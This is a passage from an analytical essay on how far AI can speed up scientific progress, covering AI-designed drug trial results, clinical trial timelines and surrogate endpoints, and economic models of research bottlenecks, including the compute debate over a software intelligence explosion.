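The Phase II result is very weak evidence of an improvement. If ten ordinary drugs each had a 29% chance of success, four or more would succeed nearly a third of the time. With four successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 12% to 74%, so AI could have made drugs much better or much worse. By the same calculation, luck is very unlikely to explain the Phase I result. But Phase I mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug, and AI companies may have chosen easier targets. Large drugmakers also drop some drugs for commercial reasons after Phase I, which lowers the industry's average.

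Later counts are slightly more favourable. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies now get through Phase II, compared with 29% for the industry, though it says the data are limited. A Goldman Sachs analysis of about 100 AI-developed drugs, described in Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?*, estimates an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with 6% historically. The 10% must partly be a projection, because none of these drugs has been approved.

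The investment-data company PitchBook is more optimistic and thinks the overall success rate could rise from 8% to 18%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Changing the first two rows of the table of phases to 85% and 40%, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives almost exactly 18%. The forecast therefore relies heavily on those ten Phase II trials.

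Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most closely watched AI drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says AI both identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says it took 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the molecule, compared with the usual three to four years.

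The company tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China for 12 weeks, mainly to check its safety. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. The 118-millilitre difference is encouraging, since patients with this disease normally get worse. But going by the published confidence intervals, it is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

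A Phase III trial began in September 2026. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that it will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites and should finish at the end of 2029. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, acknowledges that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials and says too few have completed the later stages.

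**Zasocitinib**, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics, reported success in two Phase III trials in December 2025, and expects an FDA decision in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines machine learning with physics simulations of how molecules interact. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says people didn't hear about it "because we weren't calling it AI".

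What the drug was designed to do matters more than the label. Zasocitinib blocks a protein called TYK2, as does another psoriasis drug that the FDA approved in 2022. Zasocitinib's success would show that computers can help design a very good drug for a known target, but it would be little evidence that AI can find new targets.

**Failures.** In 2020 Exscientia and a Japanese partner began testing DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that they promoted as the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials. The partner dropped it after Phase I. BenevolentAI's eczema drug seemed safe in a Phase IIa trial in 2023, but it didn't reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo. The company later restructured and left the stock exchange (Rogelberg, 2025, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*).

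In May 2025, Recursion shelved three drugs, including REC-994, which was meant to treat a disease that causes abnormal blood vessels in the brain. Researchers had turned off a gene linked to the disease in human cells, then used image-recognition software to find compounds that made the cells look healthy again. In an early trial, brain scans suggested that the highest dose might be helping, but longer treatment didn't confirm it. The software may have classified the cells correctly, but their healthy appearance wasn't a good enough predictor of whether patients would improve.

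### Better selection or more crowding

PitchBook suggests that the high Phase I rate may reflect a better choice of targets. But *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI drugs run into the same difficulties in Phase II as other drugs.

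Bruce Booth, a partner at the investment firm Atlas Venture who has long backed computational drug discovery, worries that AI will produce too many similar drugs. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his October 2026 essay on drug abundance. Booth argues that AI lets small teams design molecules that once required large research departments. But the models are trained on known targets and molecules and predict poorly outside them, so the teams end up working in the same areas. He counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and more than 30 against each of at least 30 targets.

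He expects these programmes to compete for animal-testing laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many of the drugs to lose out to existing treatments. He thinks the industry's productivity will fall for three to five years and may then improve. He compares this with the sequencing of the human genome. A 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that the genome would flood companies with untested targets, raising their failure rates and costs, and productivity did decline for much of the following period.

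The crowding is well documented, though AI is only one cause. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while the FDA still approves around 50 new ones a year. Formation Bio sells faster drug development, so it benefits if people believe discovery is no longer the bottleneck. Crowding may benefit patients, as Booth accepts, because the best of 100 similar drugs could be much better than the first, though investors in the other 99 would do less well.

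Crowding also makes success rates harder to interpret. A drug against a proven target is more likely to work, so AI companies could raise their Phase II success rate just by choosing proven targets. To find out whether AI has improved selection, researchers would have to compare AI-derived and conventional drugs whose targets are equally unfamiliar. Detecting even an increase from 29% to 40% with 80% power would take about 300 drugs in each group, and AI-focused companies have completed far fewer Phase II trials than that.

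## Medicine: how long human trials take

Even a drug that works has to go through human trials before it can be approved. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of about 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval. Phase I took 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6, Phase III 3.3 and the regulator's decision 1.3.

A phase usually lasts longer than any one trial in it. According to *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, a drug's path through development includes an average of 1.7 Phase I trials, 2.0 Phase II trials and 2.8 Phase III trials. Some of these run at the same time, but companies also pause between phases to study the results, raise money and decide whether to continue.

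### The parts of a trial

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results. The trial can begin after 30 days if the agency doesn't object and an ethics committee has approved it. The company also needs a contract with each hospital. Then it has to find patients, treat them, track their health and get the results reviewed.

| Part | Typical time | What sets it |
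|---|---|---|
| Permission and contracts | 30 days for the FDA's first check, often months for hospitals | Administration |
| Recruitment | 18 months in Phase III | Mostly administration, partly how rare the disease is |
| Treatment | From one injection to several years | Biology |
| Follow-up | Weeks to years | Biology |
| Regulator's review | 8 to 12 months if the first application succeeds | Administration |

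*Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) examined company-funded Phase III trials. For those completed between 2016 and 2019, the median recruitment time was 18 months and the median trial length was 28 months, up from 13 and 22 months in 2008–2011. Only 606 trials had usable recruitment dates, but if they are typical, companies spend more than half of a Phase III trial recruiting patients. The median trial had 64 sites, and a typical site recruited one patient every two and a half months.

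AI could help with recruitment without predicting any biology, for example by searching medical records for suitable patients. Halving recruitment time would save nine months. Treatment and follow-up are harder to shorten, and their length depends heavily on the disease. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* reports that the average study lasted 1.1 years for eye and ear drugs and 3.9 years for cancer and immune-system drugs.

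### Waiting for enough events

Many late trials count events, such as heart attacks, fractures or deaths. The *hazard ratio*, HR, is the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. If the groups are the same size, the number of events that the trial needs in total is about

events = 4 × 7.84 / (ln HR)²

As in the sample-size rule for averages, the effect, here ln HR, has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. That standard error is roughly 2/√events, so the trial needs about (2 × 2.8 / ln HR)² = 4 × 7.84 / (ln HR)² events.

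Suppose a drug cuts the rate of heart attacks by 20%, a hazard ratio (HR) of 0.8. The trial needs about 630 heart attacks to detect this effect. If it has 10,000 people, split evenly between treatment and control, and 2% of the control group have a heart attack each year, there will be about 100 heart attacks a year among the controls and 80 among the treated patients. At 180 a year, the trial will take 3.5 years to reach 630.

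| Trial | Events needed | Events per year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, 2% yearly rate, drug prevents 20% of events | 630 | 180 | 3.5 years |
| Drug prevents 50% | 65 | 150 | 5 months |
| Drug prevents 10% | 2,800 | 190 | 15 years |
| 20,000 people | 630 | 360 | 21 months |
| 10% yearly rate | 630 | 900 | 8 months |

Each row after the first changes only one thing. The drug's strength makes the largest difference, which supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. His example is the average cancer drug, which extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects that researchers have to measure carefully.

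The figures in the table are calculated as if everybody joined on the first day and the drug started working immediately. But at the typical rate of one patient per site every two and a half months, even 1,000 sites would take 25 months to recruit 10,000 people.

Effective drugs can also make later trials longer. Suppose an existing drug cuts the yearly rate from 2% to 1.2%, and a new one would cut it to 0.8%. A trial of 10,000 people could show in about three months that the new drug works better than a placebo. But doctors can't ethically give a placebo to high-risk patients who would otherwise get an effective drug. A trial of the same size comparing the new drug with the existing one would take almost two years.

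### The case of osteoporosis

Mary Bouxsein, who studies bones at Harvard, warned in 2008 that this was happening in osteoporosis. The disease weakens bones and affects more than 10 million Americans, mostly women past menopause. About a quarter of people who break a hip because of it die within a year.

Researchers have an unusually good animal test for osteoporosis drugs. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that in women after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help women. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet she counts only two drugs left in late-stage development, even though a good animal test and a large market should attract companies.

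Most people with weak bones don't break one in any given year, so a Phase III trial of a drug to prevent fractures needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes Merck's programme to develop one such drug, odanacatib. The programme lasted 12 years, enrolled more than 16,000 women and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. The drug prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it after finding that it increased the risk of stroke.

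The two accounts are not independent, since Teslo, who campaigns for cheaper trials, also worked on the case study. Some of the Institute's own evidence suggests other reasons for the lack of investment. Fewer than 15% of patients get any treatment after a fracture, and few have taken romosozumab, a strong drug approved in 2019, because of its cost, the need for injections and a warning about heart risks. A company might hesitate to enter this market even if trials were cheap. But the cost of trials alone is enough to exclude small companies, and the head of one told the Institute she could not afford a fracture trial.

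### Bone density instead of fractures

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement used in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious choice is bone mineral density, which doctors have measured with X-rays since the 1980s. In 2013, Bouxsein and others started a project called SABRE to find out whether changes in density predict changes in fracture risk.

The researchers needed no new patients, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured bone density. By 2018 they had combined data on more than 150,000 people from about 50 trials. For both spinal and other fractures, at least one density measurement explained more than 65% of the variation between trials in how well the drugs prevented them (R² > 0.65).

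On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for post-menopausal women at risk of fracture. The Institute for Progress had estimated that density trials would need 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. The decision reduces the number of patients needed by at least 90%, but trials will take longer than the Institute estimated, because a company still has to recruit the patients and then wait two years to measure the change.

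SABRE took 12 years to get this decision. Most of the early work was finding old datasets, some of which had changed owners when companies merged, and negotiating with each owner's lawyers. The project had only about $2 million, some of it from the National Dairy Council. It made its first formal submission to the FDA in 2018, and the agency missed its own January 2025 deadline by almost a year. AI could have done the statistics faster, but that would have saved little time.

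Smaller trials also reveal less about safety. A trial needs about 380 strokes to detect a one-third increase in stroke risk, according to the formula for events. A thousand women would have far fewer strokes than that in two years, so a bone-density trial could easily have missed the increased stroke risk with odanacatib.

### When a surrogate misleads

Regulators had reason to be careful, because in an earlier trial fluoride had made patients' bones denser without preventing fractures. It had replaced part of the bone's mineral with a denser, more brittle one. Most other osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate new growth, so density is a better guide to their effects. But a drug that works in a new way could also increase density without preventing fractures.

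People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives, using only patients whose extra beats had responded to the drugs. Debra Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

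The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also had other effects on the heart that killed people. An AI trained to find drugs that suppress extra beats would have ranked these two highly.

Surrogates affect which drugs companies try to develop. In a 2015 study of cancer research cited by Teslo, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that the FDA relied on surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half of those in solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The two differ in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because patents keep running during a trial and a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Budish and his colleagues estimated that getting drugs to market a year sooner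 would increase investment by 7 to 23%.

### Two fast trials during the pandemic

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how quickly testing can go when almost everything favours it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had a design two days later.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
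| Making the first batch and preparing the first trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, until Phase III began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase III, until the first results | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| More follow-up and the FDA's review | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of these 342 days. The design took only two days because researchers had already spent years working on similar coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines.

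Moderna's Phase III trial of its Covid vaccine enrolled more than 30,000 volunteers at 99 sites in under three months. That is about 100 per site per month, over 200 times the typical Phase III rate. Healthy adults could take part, and many wanted to. The virus was spreading fast, so 196 volunteers had caught Covid by late November, 185 of them in the placebo group. The government paid for much of the work, which let Moderna start each stage and manufacture doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked.

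Amodei thinks that the Covid vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Two months after Moderna finished designing its vaccine, nobody had yet been injected with it. The two doses were also 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only cases from 14 days after the second, so no volunteer's case could count until six weeks after their first dose. Approval in two months would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as antibody levels.

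Britain's RECOVERY trial was also fast, even though the effect it found was much smaller. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. They tested existing drugs on people in hospital with Covid, kept the forms short and collected much of the data from routine health records. Less than three months later, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients who received it had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received only usual care.

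So many patients died within a month that the comparison included almost 1,600 deaths. The heart-attack trial in the first row of the earlier table would take about nine years to record as many events. RECOVERY could also skip the early phases because doctors had prescribed dexamethasone for decades. Its methods for recruiting patients and collecting data would speed up trials of many other diseases, but they would not make slow diseases progress faster.

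### Could a trial take one year?

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed clinical trials with Amodei, who said they would become "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then said, "suppose it takes a year". Teslo wrote an article in reply to this exchange and attributed the one-year figure to Amodei. Amodei didn't give that figure in the interview, but he mentioned a delay of about one year "end-to-end for a drug" in his 2024 essay.

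Teslo argues that the forecast confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. A better molecule doesn't make it easier to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, and its benefits and side effects still take time to appear. She also doubts that AI will soon design drugs so reliable that trials become a formality. To do that, AI would need much more data from people, and those data come from trials.

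Slow recruitment and slow diseases lengthen trials, but a trial's length also depends on how well the drug works. If a drug prevents half of the events it targets, such as heart attacks, its trial needs to record about a tenth as many events to show a benefit as it would if the drug prevented a fifth. A one-year Phase III trial is therefore realistic for a strong drug whose benefits appear within weeks or months, as they do with many infections and skin diseases. It is much less realistic for a drug that takes two years to strengthen bones, and it can't reveal a side effect that starts in the third year.

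Going from the first human dose to approval within a year is even harder, because the earlier phases also have to fit into that year. Moderna did it in nine months, under conditions that very few drugs will have.

A reader's comment on Teslo's Asimov Press article objects that she has today's AI in mind, and that a much more capable system might invent laboratory-grown organs or simulations that give results 100 times faster than trials and predict what happens in people with 99% certainty. This may happen eventually, but, as with Starship's flights, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row to show that such a system is wrong less than 1% of the time. They could test some of its predictions on old drugs whose effects are already known, if the system hadn't learned the answers in training. For diseases with few good drugs, they would have to wait for new trials.

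Amodei told Patel that he worries about a different delay. He expects AI to discover more drugs than the approval process can handle, and thinks regulators could drop some requirements designed for drugs that barely work. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, accepts that the FDA can't review every AI-designed drug under an old template, but says that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients. The two views are compatible if the drug has had a large effect in actual patients.

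### Reforms and their limits

The FDA has begun to shorten the administrative parts of drug development. In June 2025 it announced a voucher program that promised reviews of selected drugs in one or two months, which could save most of a year. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, backed by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the two the agency had traditionally expected. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so this change will probably do more to reduce costs and the number of patients needed than to save time.

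Teslo also wants the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites start giving patients the drug about twice as fast. This evidence is informal, but faster early trials would be valuable because each trial affects the design of the next.

*Virtual control groups* use records of past subjects in place of some or all of a trial's controls. Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development* describes their use in animal studies, where researchers still run them alongside live controls. In human trials they could reduce the number of new patients needed, but past patients may have been healthier or had worse care. A safer method keeps the randomised controls and adjusts the results for differences between patients that a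 model predicted. The European Medicines Agency endorsed one version in 2022. If the correlation between predicted and actual results is 0.5, the trial needs up to 25% fewer patients, but with either method researchers must still follow each patient for just as long.

Organ chips are small devices in which human cells grow in channels, with fluid flowing past them as blood would. Lorna Ewart and colleagues (2022) tested 27 drugs, a small number, on liver chips. The chips detected 87% of the drugs that had damaged patients' livers and didn't wrongly flag any of the others. Such chips could keep dangerous drugs out of trials and replace some animal tests, but they can't show whether a drug will prevent strokes over five years.

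In a *challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can cut the wait for infections from months to days. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on the basis of one. Researchers can do this only with infections that doctors can treat or that are very unlikely to harm the volunteers. Challenge trials also take time to prepare. Britain's first Covid challenge trial began in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. A trial of a few dozen young, healthy volunteers also can't show how well a vaccine protects older people or whether it has rare side effects.

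### Trials of drugs against ageing

A drug that slows ageing would be the hardest to test. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, and the death rate doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If a drug immediately cut deaths by 20%, a trial with 10,000 people aged 70 would take about three years. With 10,000 people aged 40, about 0.2% of whom die each year, it would take about 16 years, even allowing for the rise in their death rate as they age.

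However, a drug that slows ageing might not cut deaths immediately. In a short trial, even a very good drug could have little effect on deaths, the most important measure. Suppose a drug makes the death rate double every ten years instead of every eight. The death rate would be only 3% lower than without the drug after two years of treatment, 13% lower after eight years, and 29% lower after 20 years.

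Researchers can get more events by counting diseases as well as deaths. Nir Barzilai and colleagues have proposed giving either the cheap diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. They would count heart attacks, strokes, cancers, dementia and deaths. They spent most of the decade after proposing the trial looking for money, partly because no company can expect to profit from a drug whose patents ran out long ago.

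*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that feedback on treatments for ageing will take years to decades however clever AI becomes. Amodei hopes to avoid the wait with *biomarkers*, measurements that would show within months whether someone is ageing more slowly. He adds that biomarkers must stay reliable when drugs are designed to improve their readings. The extra heartbeats measured in CAST did not meet this requirement.

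Biomarkers of ageing don't yet agree with one another. In a trial called CALERIE, 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to eat 25% less for two years. When Waziry and colleagues (2023) analysed the participants' blood, one measure suggested that eating less had slowed ageing by 2 to 3%, while two other widely used measures showed no effect. Nobody can yet tell from the trial which measure is right, because too few participants have died.

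AI may well find a better biomarker in existing data. Researchers could then check it on frozen blood from old trials of drugs that reduced deaths, such as statins, though those drugs may have prevented heart disease without slowing ageing. SABRE could validate bone density because about 50 trials had measured both bone density and fractures. No such set of trials exists for ageing, because no drug has yet been shown to slow it in people. The first trials to show that a drug does so will have to run long enough to count diseases and deaths.

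## Estimates of the total delay

How much slow testing delays progress overall depends on how far better reasoning can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists have a standard formula for questions like this, the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the number of experiments, L is the amount of reasoning and Y is the speed of progress. Each is a multiple of its present value, so all three start at 1. The number a sets how much experiments matter at the start. If it is 0.5, a 1% increase in experiments helps as much as a 1% increase in reasoning. ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and as ρ becomes more negative, each becomes less useful without the other.

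Suppose AI supplies unlimited reasoning while the number of experiments stays the same. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows, so the speed of progress, Y, approaches a^(1/ρ) but never exceeds it. The table shows the speed of progress when a is 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times as much reasoning | 1,000 times as much | Unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
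| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |

The value of ρ makes little difference with ten times as much reasoning, but with unlimited reasoning, research goes twice as fast or 32 times as fast depending on ρ. At ρ = −1 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with a as the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up.

ρ is hard to measure. Most estimates are for workers and machines in ordinary production, and they range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). That range puts the cap between about 2 and 100.

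### Scarce computing in AI research

Davidson is interested in ρ because of AI research. If AI systems could improve their own algorithms, each improvement might speed up the next without any new chips. He calls this a software intelligence explosion. Here K is the computing available for experiments, and the dispute is over whether a fixed supply of chips would stop the acceleration.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argued that the need for experiments would probably limit how fast AI research could go, because researchers can't work out in advance which training methods are best. Epoch said nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had found a value equivalent to −0.4. If a is 0.5, this value caps progress at about six times its present speed. Progress would then slow down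 again, because later improvements are harder to find and need more experiments.

Davidson replies that manufacturing is a poor guide. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply the amount of reasoning by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a research laboratory would surely gain more from brilliant staff than a washing-machine factory would.

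Davidson also argues that better algorithms would allow more experiments. If they halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that those models keep growing. Davidson points out that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though companies could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing.

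He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of chips would matter only in the later stages. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, meaning software improvements within a year worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computing. He describes the post as thrown together quickly.

One commenter on the post made a stronger argument from history. Since 2012, the computing available for AI experiments has grown about 100 million times, and the number of researchers perhaps a few thousand times. If computing and researchers were poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers should have made extra chips nearly useless by now, but companies keep buying them. Another commenter replied that chips also became much cheaper over those years while wages rose, so companies would have bought more computing per researcher even if the two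 were poor substitutes. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how strongly companies respond to such a change in relative prices. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers and companies use about 20% more of it per researcher, σ is about 2. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), any σ below 1 means a negative ρ and a cap.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first estimate of this kind for leading AI companies. In its main model, computing and researchers were strong substitutes, so there would be no cap. In its second model, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, they could hardly replace each other (σ was about zero), so extra reasoning alone would hardly speed up progress.

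Neither result is believable if taken literally. If the inputs were strong substitutes, a company could make progress without running any experiments. If σ were zero, the high salaries that AI companies pay their best researchers would make little sense. Whitfill and Wu had little data on computing and wages, and they suggest randomised trials to get a better estimate. The main lesson of their work is that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

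Newer economic models haven't settled this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five shortages that could each weaken the feedback: researchers, data, and computing for experiments, for running AI agents and for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human reasoning in research, but leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training.

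AI research is also unusually easy to speed up, because a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. A study of ageing in mice still has to wait for the mice to age. Another commenter told Davidson that nobody gets better at chemistry just by running experiments on computer chips. Davidson expects that a very capable AI could quickly gather more chemical experience than a human expert has, but he agrees that the need to gather it would be a bottleneck.

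### Three features of a research field

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to compare fields. His model divides research into many tasks, each done by people or machines, and the effect of AI depends on three things:

- the share of tasks that AI can do
- how good it is at them, relative to its cost
- the strength of the bottlenecks, θ, which plays the same role as ρ.

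He usually sets θ at −1. This value comes from a study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. The study compared teams of people, so the figure may not apply to people working with machines.

About two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to everything else. If all the tasks that machines already do became infinitely productive and laboratories kept spending as before, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. But laboratories would no longer need to spend a third of their money on machines, so they could pay for 1.5 times as much human work, making progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast overall. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest depend on things such as microscopes and buildings, the figure falls to 1.44.

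AI would make a much larger difference by taking over tasks that people do now.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. The millions of AI geniuses that Amodei envisions wouldn't make progress ten times faster if people still had to do more than about half of the research tasks they do now.

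The figure of 225 depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every machine task becomes infinitely productive, including those done by telescopes and particle accelerators. If half of the machine spending goes on equipment that doesn't improve, the same formula gives about 18. The second is that spending more on a task speeds it up. In the 225 case, laboratories do the remaining human tasks 15 times faster by spending 15 times as much on them. More money could relieve a shortage of technicians, but it can't make a patient's bones weaken sooner. Jones's figures are therefore probably too high for fields where people mainly have to wait.

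He expects superintelligent AI to greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks involve reasoning. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work, he thinks it may speed up progress only modestly. He gives no separate figures for these fields. There has already been one test of the idea in economics, his own field. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as fast.

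A small acceleration could still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times as high, instead of about 15 times.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy. They call the slow tasks *weak links*. They assume an elasticity of 0.3, or a ρ of about −2.3, which makes bottlenecks stronger than in Benjamin Jones's examples.

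They calculate that under this assumption, GDP would rise by at most 2% if AI did all the work of today's software industry with infinite productivity, because software makes up only about 2% of GDP. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than 20%, which is the CES cap again, with *a* equal to two-thirds. Charles Jones (2026) gives a simpler illustration in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

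Most of the gains in their model come from giving machines new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with the existing machines improving as they did. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, and call this measurement "heroic".

They then simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Infinite incomes are unrealistic, but they show how much the forecast depends on the assumed speed of automation.

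*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises several objections to the model. In the model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, but in practice companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. And it leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. According to the post, the model is an acceptable way to extrapolate from the past, but its parameters probably won't stay the same as AI improves.

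These are good objections to a forecast based on a shortage of human labour. If general-purpose robots became common in the 2030s, many of the weak links would disappear. The objections are weaker for slow experiments, because a robot that looks after cells still has to wait for them to divide. But the argument about incentives applies to slow experiments as well as to labour shortages. Researchers can work on the test itself, as they did when they showed that bone density could replace fractures in osteoporosis trials. Amodei is counting on new methods that remove particular waits, and none of these models includes such methods.

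The historical data behind the simulations also reflect slow adoption, so the 13% is not an estimate of how much testing alone slows progress.

### Better designs and fewer tests

The models of bottlenecks keep reasoning and experiments separate, but better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build this into a model with four stages:

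productivity of science = α × β × γ × δ

The four numbers measure how productive scientists are at finding questions (α), forming ideas (β), designing candidates (γ) and testing them (δ). For a drug, the question might be how to block a harmful protein, the idea might be to search a certain family of molecules, and each candidate is one molecule from that family. Each tested candidate has a chance γ of working, so scientists need 1/γ tests on average for each success, and δ is how many tests a scientist can do in a given time.

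Doubling γ therefore helps as much as doubling δ. If 10 to 15% of protein designs usually bind to their targets, a laboratory needs about seven to ten tests for each success. At the 27% that Claude's designs achieved, it needs about four. Better design roughly doubled the number of successes per test without making any test faster.

γ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so raising it from 27% can increase scientific productivity at most 3.7-fold. In drug development, where about 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, perfect selection would raise the number of successes per trial programme about 12 times. The model doesn't cap γ, and because it multiplies the stages, it implies that a hundredfold increase in γ would make science a hundred times more productive.

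The model also measures discoveries per scientist, not the time until a discovery. It assumes that a team has enough people to run all the tests it needs in each period, so needing fewer tests saves money but not necessarily time.

Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most with design, especially in fields with plenty of data. In medicine, they think clinical testing may be a bottleneck, and in materials science they point to the cost of making and measuring samples. In theoretical physics, they expect AI to help less even with ideas, because it may have no data to learn from. They cite a 2024 study in which Cavalli found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. This fits the idea that testing becomes more valuable when predictions are easier to make.

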